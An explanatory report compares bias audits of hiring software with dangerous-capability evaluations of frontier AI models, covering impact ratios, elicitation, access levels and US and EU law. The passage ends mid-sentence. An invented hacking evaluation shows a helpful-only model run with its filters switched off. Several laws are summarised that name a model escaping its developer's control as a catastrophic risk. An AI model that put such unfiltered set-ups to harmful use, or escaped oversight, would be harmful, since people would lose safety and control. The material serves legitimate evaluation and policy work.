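# What bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations of AI share, and where they compete

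## What a bias audit and a dangerous-capability evaluation each measure

A bias audit tests whether an automated system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people defined by traits such as sex or race. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help with, tasks that could cause catastrophic harm, such as building biological weapons or mounting serious cyberattacks. Employers and other organisations commission bias audits of software that sorts people. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time) run dangerous-capability evaluations themselves or let outside specialists run them, often before release.

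Mostly different people developed bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, and for different reasons. But in both, someone tests an AI system and reports the result to people who must decide whether to use, release or regulate it. The practical question for anyone who wants both is which tools, institutions and legal powers can serve both, and where giving money, staff time or attention to one leaves less for the other. The answer depends a good deal on what each test measures.

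### A hiring tool and the number 0.8

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's screening software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to explain the standard calculation. The selection rate is 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

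New York City's Local Law 144, which has required audits of this kind for some hiring tools since July 2023, sets no pass mark for the ratio. The pass mark people usually have in mind is the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law on job discrimination. Under the EEOC's regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", and will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths that way. Neither clause covers a ratio of exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had been selected, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

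The four-fifths rule began as a rough way for federal agencies to decide which employers to look at first. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, many employers were using pre-employment tests that often had unequal effects by race, and the agencies disagreed about how to treat them. Raghavan and Kim (2024) describe the compromise the agencies reached in 1978 in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. An employer whose test had an adverse impact had to validate it, which meant showing with a technical study that it measured something relevant to the job. An employer whose test had no adverse impact could skip the study. Validation was expensive, so the threshold for adverse impact mattered a great deal.

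Courts have generally refused to treat it as the test of discrimination. A disparate-impact claim (a claim that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group) has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If that answer succeeds, the person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

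The impact ratio is relevant only to step 1. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient at that step. Courts tend to prefer tests of statistical significance, which take account of how many people applied. A recruitment drive that brings in many more women can lower their selection rate, and an employer who deters women from applying can raise it. The EEOC's 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools, *Select Issues*, described the four-fifths rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

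So the 0.8 in the example is at most a reason to look further. It doesn't show whether the men and women were equally suited to the job, which is most of what the employer and the rejected women would argue about.

Software developers have often treated the four-fifths figure as firmer than it is. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, survey how the field built the rule into popular AI fairness toolkits. Raghavan and Kim have a related worry about when the ratio is used. Courts use statistics to look back at what a practice did to real applicants, whereas a developer who optimises a tool for the ratio can end up with a model that meets it on the developer's own data but not on the next set of applicants.

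The rule's federal legal basis is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. The opinion keeps the three steps but makes the second much easier for employers. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since announced the removal of the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding the agency's interpretive parts of the guidelines. Disparate-impact claims remain available because the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law suits, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact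 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, and anyone can still compute an impact ratio.

Bias audits also grew out of testing by outsiders. Civil-rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to the same landlord or employer and compared how each was treated. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, applied a similar method to three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from the face, using photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs erred on fewer than 1 in 100 lighter-skinned men, while the worst erred on about a third of darker-skinned women. The study measured error rates rather than selection rates, and it did not require an employer's records.

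### Breaking into a test network

Dangerous-capability evaluations are much newer than bias audits. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, argued that developers need two kinds of test to make responsible decisions about training and releasing a model. Dangerous-capability evaluations identify what the model can do, for instance in offensive hacking or manipulation, while alignment evaluations identify its propensity to use such abilities for harm. The distinction matters because a model with no harmful inclinations may still be dangerous if someone asks it to help cause harm.

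Here is one capability evaluation from start to finish, with invented figures.

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat scenario. For example, a criminal group has stolen an employee's password at a mid-sized company, but nobody in the group knows how to get from that employee's computer to the server that holds the company's backups. The evaluation tests whether a model could do this for them.

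Security specialists turn the scenario into a task. They build a small private network with weaknesses typical of real companies and put a file containing a long random string on the backup server. The model gets the password and an instruction to report the string. Scoring is easy because the model is very unlikely to guess the string. The specialists also time a skilled person on the same task, which gives them some idea of how much expertise the model would replace.

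The next step is elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, so that a low score isn't just the result of weak testing. On the first attempt, the public version of the model refuses to take part and scores zero, which reflects its safeguards and is almost no evidence of its ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that testing only the commercial product can hide a model's full ability because of its guardrails. So the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and switches off the filters that block suspicious requests. The evaluators connect the model to a command line, improve the instructions, and give it somewhere to keep notes and more time to work. They might also fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on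 similar tasks.

After all this the model finds the string in 2 runs out of 40, or 5%. That sounds low, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. If every run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 20 this is about 0.64. The same result is therefore 5% or 64%, depending on how many tries the evaluators think an attacker would get. (A real intruder who fails noisily may get only one, so the larger figure isn't automatically the right one.)

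The last element is the threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has committed to act, such as by adding safeguards before release. Suppose the developer's safety policy sets it at a 50% chance of reaching the server within 20 tries. At 64%, the model exceeds the threshold. If the evaluators had settled for a clumsy set-up in which the model succeeded in 1 run out of 100, the formula would have given 18%, and the model would have fallen below the threshold.

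Charnock and colleagues call the second outcome a false negative, meaning that the dangerous ability exists but the evaluators miss it. False positives also happen. A practice network with nobody watching the alarms may be far easier to attack than a real one, in which case the score overstates what the criminals could do.

### The two side by side

| | Bias audit | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
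| --- | --- | --- |
| Object of the test | A tool in use for a particular decision | A general-purpose model, often before release |
| Quantity | Average difference between groups | Highest ability the evaluators can reach |
| Material | Data about people, including sex and race | Tasks built by experts |
| Party under examination | Usually the employer or other user of the tool | The developer |
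| Results | Often public, at least in summary | Summary often public, details mostly confidential |

These are the typical cases, but there are many others. Developers also test general-purpose models for bias, and *Gender Shades* examined software companies, with no employer involved.

The difference in the quantity measured is probably the most fundamental, because it changes what counts as good testing. An auditor of the hiring tool wants to test it exactly as the employer runs it, on the applicants the employer really gets, because trying to make it perform better or worse would distort the measurement. Evaluators using the network task, however, spend most of their effort trying to get the model to succeed. One success shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failures show only that these evaluators couldn't get it to succeed with the methods and time they had.

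The two assessments examine different parties because control of the system differs. Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, an employer may be responsible for a discriminatory selection procedure even if an outside vendor developed it. The guidance suggested that employers ask the vendor how it had checked the tool. An employer may therefore have to answer for software it cannot see inside. A frontier developer, by contrast, holds the model, its training records and its earlier test results, and an outside evaluator has to get them from the developer.

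The reasons for confidentiality also differ. In a bias audit, applicant records are private, but the auditor can publish selection rates without naming anyone. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the expert-built tasks are sensitive because a published task may end up in the next model's training data, and one about pathogens may itself be hazardous. Developers tend to withhold the tasks and publish the results in a system card, the report released with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

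### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the vocabulary that most of the later discussion uses.

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
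- White-box access is full access to the internals, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to fine-tune it.
- Outside-the-box access is access to information about the system: documentation, source code, training data, the developer's own test results, details of how people use it.

In a "de facto" white-box arrangement, auditors can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights. The arrangement is meant for developers who fear theft.

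The categories do not fit the two examples equally well. To calculate the impact ratio of 0.8, the auditor needed the employer's records of who applied and who advanced, but no contact with the software. Those records come closest to outside-the-box access. Black-box access would allow a different bias test, such as submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Even then, Casper and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests of non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

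Evaluators can do much of the network evaluation with black-box access, provided they can query the helpful-only model with the filters off. Fine-tuning requires white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it, because evaluators with only a few days cannot design their own tests or repair ones that break.

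### Shared whole, shared in form, separate

For any given tool, institution or legal power, there are three possible verdicts on how far it serves both practices.

*Shared whole* means that the same thing serves both purposes. The best evidence would be an outside team that used a single grant of white-box access to report on both bias and hacking ability, or a regulator that used one power to demand both applicant records and capability results. A statute that only permits such double use is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the power works in practice.

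A practice is *shared in form* when people reuse its design and change its content. Thresholds seem to be an example. The four-fifths rule and the even chance of reaching the backup server are both thresholds set in advance that trigger further action, but knowing that one is set at 0.8 doesn't help anyone decide where to set the other. Evidence that a practice is shared in form should show both the common design and the work that somebody had to redo.

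*Separate* means that nothing useful transfers between the two kinds of evaluation. This is harder to establish, because the lack of a known transfer may just mean that nobody has tried. Good evidence would be a failed attempt, or a requirement of one evaluation that is clearly useless for the other. For example, knowing the race and sex of 200 job applicants doesn't help an evaluator determine whether a model can break into a network.

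None of the three verdicts shows whether the practices compete. Both practices can use an engineer who can test for both kinds of harm, but they might compete for that engineer's time. Applicant records and practice networks are not shared, and the money for them may come from separate budgets.

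## What the law requires of each

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both hiring tools and frontier models, with different duties for each. American states have mostly passed separate laws for the two. Consumer-protection and computer-crime laws can apply to both because they cover almost any business or computer. Most of the AI-specific duties are so new that nobody has enforced them yet. For those duties, a verdict of "shared whole" means only that the text of the law permits double use.

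### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk, a category that also covers other listed sensitive uses, such as credit, and safety components of regulated products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the tool or sells it under its own name. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any it finds. The provider must also keep a technical file that includes signed and dated test reports and covers the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people and its potentially discriminatory effects.

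The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. If a vendor's hiring tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the vendor may well have to investigate the gap, but the Act sets no threshold for an acceptable gap and does not require the vendor to publish it. The vendor also assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. The Act uses outside certifiers mainly for biometric systems and for products that already need them.

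A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model capable enough that the Act places extra duties on its developer. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

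| | High-risk system, such as a hiring tool | Systemic-risk model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Technical file for regulators, instructions for the employer | Technical file for regulators, information for companies that build on the model |
| Testing | Bias checks on data, tests of accuracy and robustness | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Outside audit | None for most listed uses | None in the Act itself, though the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators |
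| Enforcer | Mostly national authorities | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | Duties on 2 August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |

The two sets of duties overlap in the definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. On a plain reading, a frontier developer's duty to assess systemic risks can extend to large-scale discrimination. The technical file for any general-purpose model must also describe the developer's methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable.

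The Code of Practice is much narrower. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination in the main list. In the final version, signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, among other broad types of risk, when they look for risks beyond those four. A developer that considers discrimination and decides it isn't a systemic risk has probably met that requirement.

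So the statutory definition applies in full to both bias and dangerous capabilities, but only the Code's general steps do. Identifying a risk, testing for it and setting a level at which to act would work for bias too, though a developer would have to write new tests and choose new thresholds.

### The delay of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most duties on high-risk AI systems. It was adopted on 8 July, published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and took effect on 27 July. Duties for listed uses such as hiring had been due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

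The dates for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a frontier developer for inadequate adversarial testing, while a vendor of hiring software will have no bias-checking duty under the Act for another year.

According to the regulation's recitals, the August date was postponed because the harmonised standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were behind schedule, and keeping the date would have raised costs without justification. Harmonised standards are technical documents that define phrases like "sufficiently representative" data in terms a company can check. A company that follows them is presumed to comply.

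A more suspicious reading is that bias lost priority, and there is some support for it. Frontier developers had no harmonised standards either, but the Commission went ahead with a code of practice. According to the amendment's recitals, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A similar stopgap for bias checks was surely possible, and the Commission was itself responsible for some of the missing material, such as guidance and "common specifications". The delay may also have lasting effects. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the cut-off date doesn't have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly, so a later start probably exempts more hiring tools.

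But the delay covers the whole high-risk chapter, including cybersecurity, human oversight and the safety of medical devices, and the amendment leaves the bias checks in Article 10 in place. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The official reason seems to explain the delay better than a decision to downgrade bias. Still, the effect on vendors is the same either way for 16 months, and of the two kinds of testing, a regulator with limited staff can now enforce only dangerous-capability evaluation.

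One part of the amendment makes bias testing easier. EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which an auditor may need in order to compare groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. This would include a frontier developer that wants to test its chatbot for discrimination. A company may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

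The company must also keep the data from being "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", which looks like an obstacle to sharing it with an outside auditor. Article 4a does not require testing. The conclusion for dangerous-capability evaluations, which don't need such data, is separate.

The more important change for sharing is to the AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models. The amendment gives it exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. It has all the powers of a national market-surveillance authority over these systems. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could in principle demand both the tool's bias file and the model's adversarial-testing results,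 once both sets of duties apply. On paper, this is probably the clearest case in any of the AI-specific laws of one regulator overseeing both kinds of testing.

The two could also compete for the AI Office's staff, since an investigator working on a model's hacking ability has less time to examine a hiring tool. National authorities can ask the office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. The recitals call on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but "without prejudice" to the EU's budget procedure, so they do not guarantee funding.

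### What Colorado dropped

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the most ambitious American law on bias in automated decisions. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer, for instance, would have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments that examined whether its tool might discriminate.

None of that took practical effect. The law had been due to start on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against its enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general also confirmed that the old law would not be enforced over the summer. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced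 by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the frontier developer xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly requires disclosure. It does not require anyone to test for bias, write an impact assessment or hire an auditor.

- The software's developer must already have given the employer a description of its intended uses, known limitations and the categories of data used to train it.
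- The employer must have told her that it uses such software, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain what part the software played and how she can ask for more information.
- She can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the software.

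These documents could help her find an error in her own file, but they won't show that the tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, because nobody has to calculate those figures.

A person can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the new law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the employer according to what each did. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or marketed it. Contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are void, and Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to check their AI contracts for such clauses immediately. Vendors and employers therefore both have some financial reason to test, but it is weaker than it might be because compliance with the new law is no defence. Following the 2024 law would have given a company a presumption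 that it had taken reasonable care.

The legislature expected enforcement to be light. It gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, companies will generally get 60 days to fix it before enforcement begins.

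Colorado's law largely leaves frontier models uncovered. It exempts technology that converses with consumers in natural language, provided that nobody markets or intends it for decisions about things like jobs and loans and that its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore avoid the law by including that prohibition in its terms. Colorado's documentation duty is similar in form to those in other states' frontier laws, which also require developers to write down intended uses and restrictions. Its rights to human review and correction have no counterpart in those laws, because when a model turns out to be good at hacking, there is no decision about an individual for that person to contest.

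### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million women would not qualify, because the rejections would cause no physical injury or property damage and would not be a single incident.

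The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, but once it publishes them it must comply with them or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

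The law does not require an outside audit. Developers must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully report no involvement. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

California's SB 53 requires disclosure to the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Under its EU counterpart, much of the documentation goes to regulators and stays confidential. Developers in California may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

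New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. It requires slightly more detail, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description only of how it "approaches" them.

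Here too, the original bill lost an audit requirement before the legislature passed it, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

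Both laws are separate from the rules on bias audits. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts RAISE with most other state AI laws and proposals, which concern bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. Whistleblower protections differ too. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An employee at the same company who finds that its model discriminates against Black users has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

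New York's choice of regulator is more promising. RAISE creates an office with rulemaking power inside the Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises insurers, and in a 2024 circular letter it told them to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination and suggested the impact ratio as one measure. One department will therefore oversee both bias tests and frontier developers' catastrophic-risk reports, though it is not yet clear whether the people doing the two jobs will share any of their work.

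By the end of 2026, neither Colorado nor California had a general law requiring employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, and no state had one requiring frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. New York City, which requires bias audits, is a local exception. Drafts of both kinds of law had included outside audits or mandatory assessments. Both have failed to spread audits in much the same way, which is evidence against the idea that legislators simply traded one for the other.

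### California's auditors for hire

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company under assessment may pay the assessor, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under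 the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The law covers any AI system or model and is not limited to one kind of harm. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which in California includes both SB 53 and a long-standing ban on discrimination in employment.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the earliest version of the bill would have required applicants to submit plans for cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. Certification would have given a developer a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Legislators dropped both the list and the presumption. The resulting version is vaguer and has less legal force, but it is much easier to use for bias audits.

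California already had a rule for bias with a similar effect in court. Under the state Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer did or did not test for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim. In both cases a company may skip testing, but its failure to test, or a poor test, can come up at trial.

AB 1405 is stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Registered auditors must follow independence rules, including a ban on looking for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The removal of that ban will matter in a small field where developers and evaluators hire from the same pool.

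BSA, a trade association of software companies, objected that the state was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. It added that methods differ with the type of system, the risk and the setting. This is a fair caution against reading too much into the verdict on SB 813. On paper, the same registration rules, independence rules and designation process cover both bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations. But being good at calculating impact ratios doesn't qualify an organisation to judge whether a model can help build a pathogen, and if the agency's criteria ignore that difference, a buyer will learn little from a designation about an organisation's competence at either task. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.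 If she is right, the criteria due in 2028 may determine whether California has a single profession for both kinds of work or a separate one for each.

### Powers over any business

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that predates the electronic computer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC does not have to show that the injury is discriminatory or catastrophic.

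The FTC used this power in a bias case in December 2023, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the company had used facial-recognition software in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. It alleged that false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned the company from using such software for surveillance for five years. In effect, the FTC treated the lack of a bias test as part of an unfair practice, although no statute required one.

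Deception is a simpler basis for a legal case. In December 2024 the FTC brought one against the vendor IntelliVision for advertising its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The same theory would cover a frontier developer that published false results of a hacking evaluation. SB 53 also specifically bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

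In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency has thus used the same power over both biased software and the safety of frontier models, which makes this the best-supported example of American law covering both. But the investigation has produced no public finding, and a demand for records about safeguards isn't necessarily a demand for capability-test results.

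How a general power is used also depends heavily on who holds it. An executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's original law as likely to force AI models to produce false outputs, and directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". On that theory, the FTC, which penalised Rite Aid for failing to check for bias, could treat some corrections for bias as deceptive. The statute does not prevent it from pursuing frontier safety while neglecting or even opposing bias audits.

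California's unfair-competition law, which doesn't depend on a federal agency, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, including one against discrimination. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under it. The nonprofits seek to block further development of the most advanced models and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

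A private plaintiff under the unfair-competition law must have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the lawsuit concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time diverted to fighting a practice as a loss. A rejected job applicant can point to a more ordinary loss, but would normally sue under discrimination law, which offers damages. The unfair-competition law offers private plaintiffs only injunctions and the return of money. On paper, the law applies fully to both bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, and a case on its application to frontier AI is now before a court.

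### Testers without permission

All the duties described so far fall on companies or on auditors they hire. *Gender Shades* required no one's permission, and neither did earlier tests that used matched pairs of testers. Whether outsiders can lawfully test today's systems without permission depends on computer-crime law, copyright law and the terms that users accept.

The leading case on computer crime came from bias research. Christian Sandvig and other academics wanted to create fake job-seeker and employer accounts on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms of service forbade this, and the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the act. Since the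 researchers' plan therefore would not violate the act, the judge dismissed the case as moot.

Someone who opens an account under a false name to see whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack can rely on this reasoning as fully as a bias auditor can. However, it is only a trial court's opinion. The Supreme Court read the hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether breaching limits set by contracts or policies can ever violate it.

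Copyright law has been less accommodating. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One already exists for good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners sought another for research on generative AI, focusing at first mainly on bias and later adding other harmful outputs. The Librarian refused, on the Copyright Office's advice. The office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that the researchers' real problem was companies' control over their own platforms and accounts, rather than the Act. Both kinds of tester must therefore rely on the security exemption, which fits neither very well, because neither a biased answer nor an ability to write malicious code is a security flaw in the usual sense.

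The Copyright Office's diagnosis seems right, because a company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account without going to court. The image generator Midjourney did this to the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that it reproduced film stills. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) therefore proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, they would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, they would protect researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or by giving those who are suspended a proper appeal.

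The proposal's promise not to retaliate covers both fields equally, but it would help bias testers more. They can learn a great deal from the public version of a product, since that is the version that affects people. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need the helpful-only model with the filters off, and a promise not to sue doesn't give them access to it. The conditions would also have to differ, because a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse career advice to women can publish the transcripts, but one who obtains a working recipe for a pathogen should not.

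Legislators have so far left the protection of outside testers mostly to the companies. SB 53 protects employees and SB 813 deals with auditors who have a client, but neither they nor Colorado's new law protects an outsider who tests without permission. The EU's Code of Practice has a clause on access for outside evaluators, which applies only to developers that sign the Code. The EU's July amendment does recognise one narrow kind of protected testing. Its recitals say it is legitimate to red-team a system to check that it cannot produce child sexual abuse material, where national law provides a defence for such testing.

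## Theory: what an auditor can conclude from test results

Even an auditor with full legal power to test a system sees only a sample of what it does, such as its decisions on some applicants or some of its attempts at a task. Bias auditors and capability evaluators use much of the same statistics to draw conclusions from that sample, but they differ over what it is supposed to represent.

### Whether 50% and 40% really differ

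In the hiring example, the software advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose these 200 people are a random sample of everyone the tool might screen. Two groups of 100 would rarely get identical selection rates even if the tool favoured neither sex, so the auditor needs to know how far the difference moves by chance. The standard error measures this. For selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n$ people each, it is

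$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.24}{100}}=0.07$$

The observed difference of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 required for significance at the usual 5% level. A tool with no real difference between the sexes would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

This result doesn't show that the tool is unbiased. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points in favour of women to about 24 points in favour of men, and an audit of this size has roughly a 30% chance of detecting a real ten-point gap.

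The chance of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. The number of people needed per group is then

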